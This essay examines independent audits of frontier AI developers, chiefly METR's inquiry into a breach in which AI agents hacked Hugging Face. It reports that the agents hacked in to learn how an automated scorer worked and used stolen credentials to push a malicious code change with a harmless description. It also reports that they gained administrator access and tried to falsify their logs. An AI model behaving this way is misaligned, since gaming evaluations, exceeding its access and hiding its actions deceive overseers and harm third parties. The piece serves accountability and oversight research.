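The investigators could not query the internal research model that did most of the hacking. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said its own researchers could not use it either. That may have been a reasonable precaution, but it meant nobody outside the company could test whether the model would do the same thing again. METR also had to ask OpenAI for data instead of searching the company's systems itself.

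METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the records. The team could not have read them all. If the roughly 1,300 transcripts averaged two million tokens each, one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 130,000 hours, or 65 working years.

The team therefore relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent under review. In one case an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change with a harmless description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR saw no sign that Sol was lying, but was not confident that its team would have noticed. Another developer's model would have been safer, though OpenAI would presumably have had to let that developer process confidential transcripts.

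### What the investigation could establish

METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. It also explained the motive more precisely than OpenAI, which wrote that the agents had inferred Hugging Face might hold material relevant to their tasks, including solutions. METR found that the agents already had a way to produce the correct answers, but expected the automated scorer to reject any answer they had obtained by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. If METR is right, hiding the answers better would not have prevented the attack.

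The agents had also looked for ways to falsify their own records. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked actions, all of them small experiments. METR found no case of an agent successfully deleting a message or altering a log afterwards, but could not rule it out. By 19 July agents had administrator access to the computers that ran Artifactory, and OpenAI did not copy the message board until 20 July.

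Under the agreed scope, METR could not examine whether the breach was part of a wider pattern, what worse things the agents might have done, or how training had produced the behaviour. The scope also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a thorough investigation needs the ability to run every model involved, complete records, interviews with staff and searches of the training data for similar incidents. METR had most of the records and spoke to nine researchers, but it had neither the main model nor the training data. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered a faster response, but METR could not examine why they did not.

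OpenAI could redact any non-public information. The private version of METR's report quoted over 100 passages from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased others. METR said OpenAI had removed nothing else important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

In a footnote to its report, METR wrote that its work depends on good relationships with companies, and that it did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators in future. These concerns affected its judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. Few auditors disclose such influences so openly. The report's praise for OpenAI probably deserves less weight than its factual findings.

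### METR's staff at Anthropic

Earlier in 2026, METR had tested broader access in a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company let METR use its most capable internal models and see their raw chains of thought, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

In October, Anthropic went further and gave a team from METR "employee-like access", as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The details come from a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. It cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed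 in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

Under the older terms, Anthropic had much more control. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and Anthropic could redact any part of the review or block it altogether. Anthropic did neither, but readers who see only the reviews a company allowed cannot tell whether it blocked others.

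METR's first major assessment after the announcement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to the report, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, far more than the categories it had announced three weeks earlier. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. This is a serious concern, since a method for speeding up AI research would be among a developer's most valuable secrets. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but readers have to trust its judgement of evidence they cannot see.

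METR's access to private documents exposed a weakness in Anthropic's self-report. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's public report in August described the speed-up from AI as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The central estimate in its private report was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the overall speed-up could plausibly exceed a factor of two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement may well have been true, but it made the company seem further from a factor of two than its own figures did.

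METR also disagreed with Anthropic on a more important point, and the redactions did not prevent it from saying so. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### OpenAI's narrower agreements

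OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee level" access in September. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) judged the programme much more restrictive than Altman had promised. One of the evaluators, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, agrees in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to that of an employee.

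The table compares three arrangements on the same terms.

| | METR's Hugging Face investigation | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the evaluator sees | Records that OpenAI supplied; interviews with staff | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams see | A handful of models, selected alignment tests, past transcripts and safety documents |
| Scope | Seven questions agreed with OpenAI | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | OpenAI's alignment tests; OpenAI decides on requests for more access |
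| Payment | None, but free use of OpenAI's models | None under METR's standard policy | None, but OpenAI covers computing costs |
| What the company can keep out of the report | Any non-public information | Narrow categories as announced; any non-public information in the November assessment | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |
| How the access ends | When OpenAI stops inviting the team back | When Anthropic withdraws it | After six weeks, with a longer assessment planned but not finalised |

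The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious restriction on Transluce. An internal-only model did most of the hacking at Hugging Face, so under this rule METR could not have published most of what it found. Transluce will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and can take disputes there. It will also report publicly which access requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

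*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), by Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, describes a team of six that will spend four months examining whether models try to undermine the controls on them during training, testing and internal use. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the conditions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but may not request redactions because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

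This rule guards against an evaluator publishing one engineer's mistaken recollection, but it also lets OpenAI keep awkward facts out of the report. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. If OpenAI won't confirm this and no log records it, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined to confirm something and how that limits Apollo's conclusions.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, and can set its own priorities within that run. Reinforcement learning is a form of training that rewards a model for good results. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will mainly report to OpenAI's researchers but will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz says Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. By the stricter definitions of a third-party audit, Goodfire is closer to a consultant than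 an auditor.

OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Security researchers commonly accept such delays, because publishing a flaw before the company has repaired it helps attackers. The argument for delay is much weaker for a finding that the company broke a promise or ignored a warning, because nobody could exploit such a finding.

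### Is embedding worth the dependence?

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the main argument for embedding. Outside evaluators used to receive a model shortly before its release, but the Hugging Face breach involved a model that OpenAI never intended to release. Many risks also depend on procedures around the model, such as how staff respond to an alert, and a test of the model alone would miss them. An embedded evaluator could have asked in June why the on-call team let the ExploitGym run continue.

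Embedding is also fast. METR agreed terms for the Hugging Face investigation within eight days of OpenAI disclosing its role, and published within another month. By contrast, the Irish regulator took about 80 working days to reject one team's request for TikTok data. An evaluator the company trusts can also assess secrets the company would never publish. Anthropic gives this as a reason for its arrangement, noting that some safety information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors.

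In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and holds no power that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges adds that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

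Gyges was writing in September, before Anthropic announced that it would give up its veto. METR's public disagreement over the warning threshold is also evidence that it can criticise Anthropic. But the point about revocable access still holds. Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. A company that expelled an evaluator after a critical report would attract attention, but it could avoid this by answering questions more slowly or letting the agreement lapse. Evaluators therefore need the right to announce any reduction in access. Apollo and Transluce have part of this right, since they can publicly explain the limits on their work.

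The shortage of evaluators makes the problem worse. METR works inside Anthropic, has an agreement with OpenAI and led the Hugging Face investigation. According to its home page, it also gives technical assistance to the European AI Office and is a partner of the UK's AI Security Institute. A regulator seeking a second opinion on a METR assessment might find METR among its own advisers. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. More evaluators would help only if they had enough access to check one another's conclusions.

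### Voluntary testing by governments

Government testers do not rely on developers for their budgets, and they can use classified knowledge of weapons that private evaluators lack. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does this testing in the United States, and the AI Security Institute does similar work in the UK. In August 2024 CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. Late that year the US and UK institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 and published their findings.

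Neither institute can compel a developer to hand over a model. A developer that disliked the results could offer less time or access for the next test, just as it could with METR. Government testers also answer to ministers, who may want good relations with the companies or care more about some risks than others.

Government tests can help show whether a problem is confined to one company. The Hugging Face investigation could not examine whether the breach was part of a wider pattern. However, METR's report notes that agents from other companies have also improvised message boards, and it links to an incident report by the UK institute.

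President Trump issued an executive order on the subject in June 2026, but the government has not published the resulting framework. Outsiders therefore cannot compare its terms, including whether a developer can block the results, with those of the private agreements.

On 29 September 2026 developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic describes as a pledge to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. OpenAI says its November agreements fulfill the accord. Mowshowitz finds that plausible, but does not think they fulfill Altman's promise. The pledge as Anthropic describes it is easy to meet, since both METR's continuing access at Anthropic and Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI would qualify.

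The accord also creates business for firms that sell audits. Such a firm may be right when it praises the accord or says developers will need a full audit to comply, but its opinion also serves as advertising. The contracts developers sign will be better evidence of the accord's value.

### Placing the agreements on a scale

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, January 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels for how much confidence an audit justifies. AAL-1 is a time-limited audit of particular systems, in which auditors take much of the company's information on trust. At higher levels, auditors examine more of the company over a longer period and rely less on its word. AAL-4 is continuous verification that should withstand deliberate deception by the company. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of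 them.

The agreements do not assign themselves a level, so any placement is a matter of judgement:

| Arrangement | Approximate level | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Government tests of a new model | AAL-1 | They cover one model for a limited time |
| Hugging Face investigation | AAL-1 | Six days, a narrow scope and records supplied by OpenAI |
| Transluce at OpenAI | AAL-1 | Six weeks with selected models and tests |
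| Apollo at OpenAI | Between AAL-1 and AAL-2 | Four months across training, testing and internal use, within set limits |
| METR at Anthropic | Close to AAL-2 | Continuing access to tools, documents and staff across the company |

None of them comes near AAL-4. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR saw no sign that OpenAI had redacted the transcripts, but it relied on the company's statement that they were unredacted. To reach a higher level, METR would have needed to retrieve the records itself or check them against copies outside OpenAI's control, such as Hugging Face's own logs.
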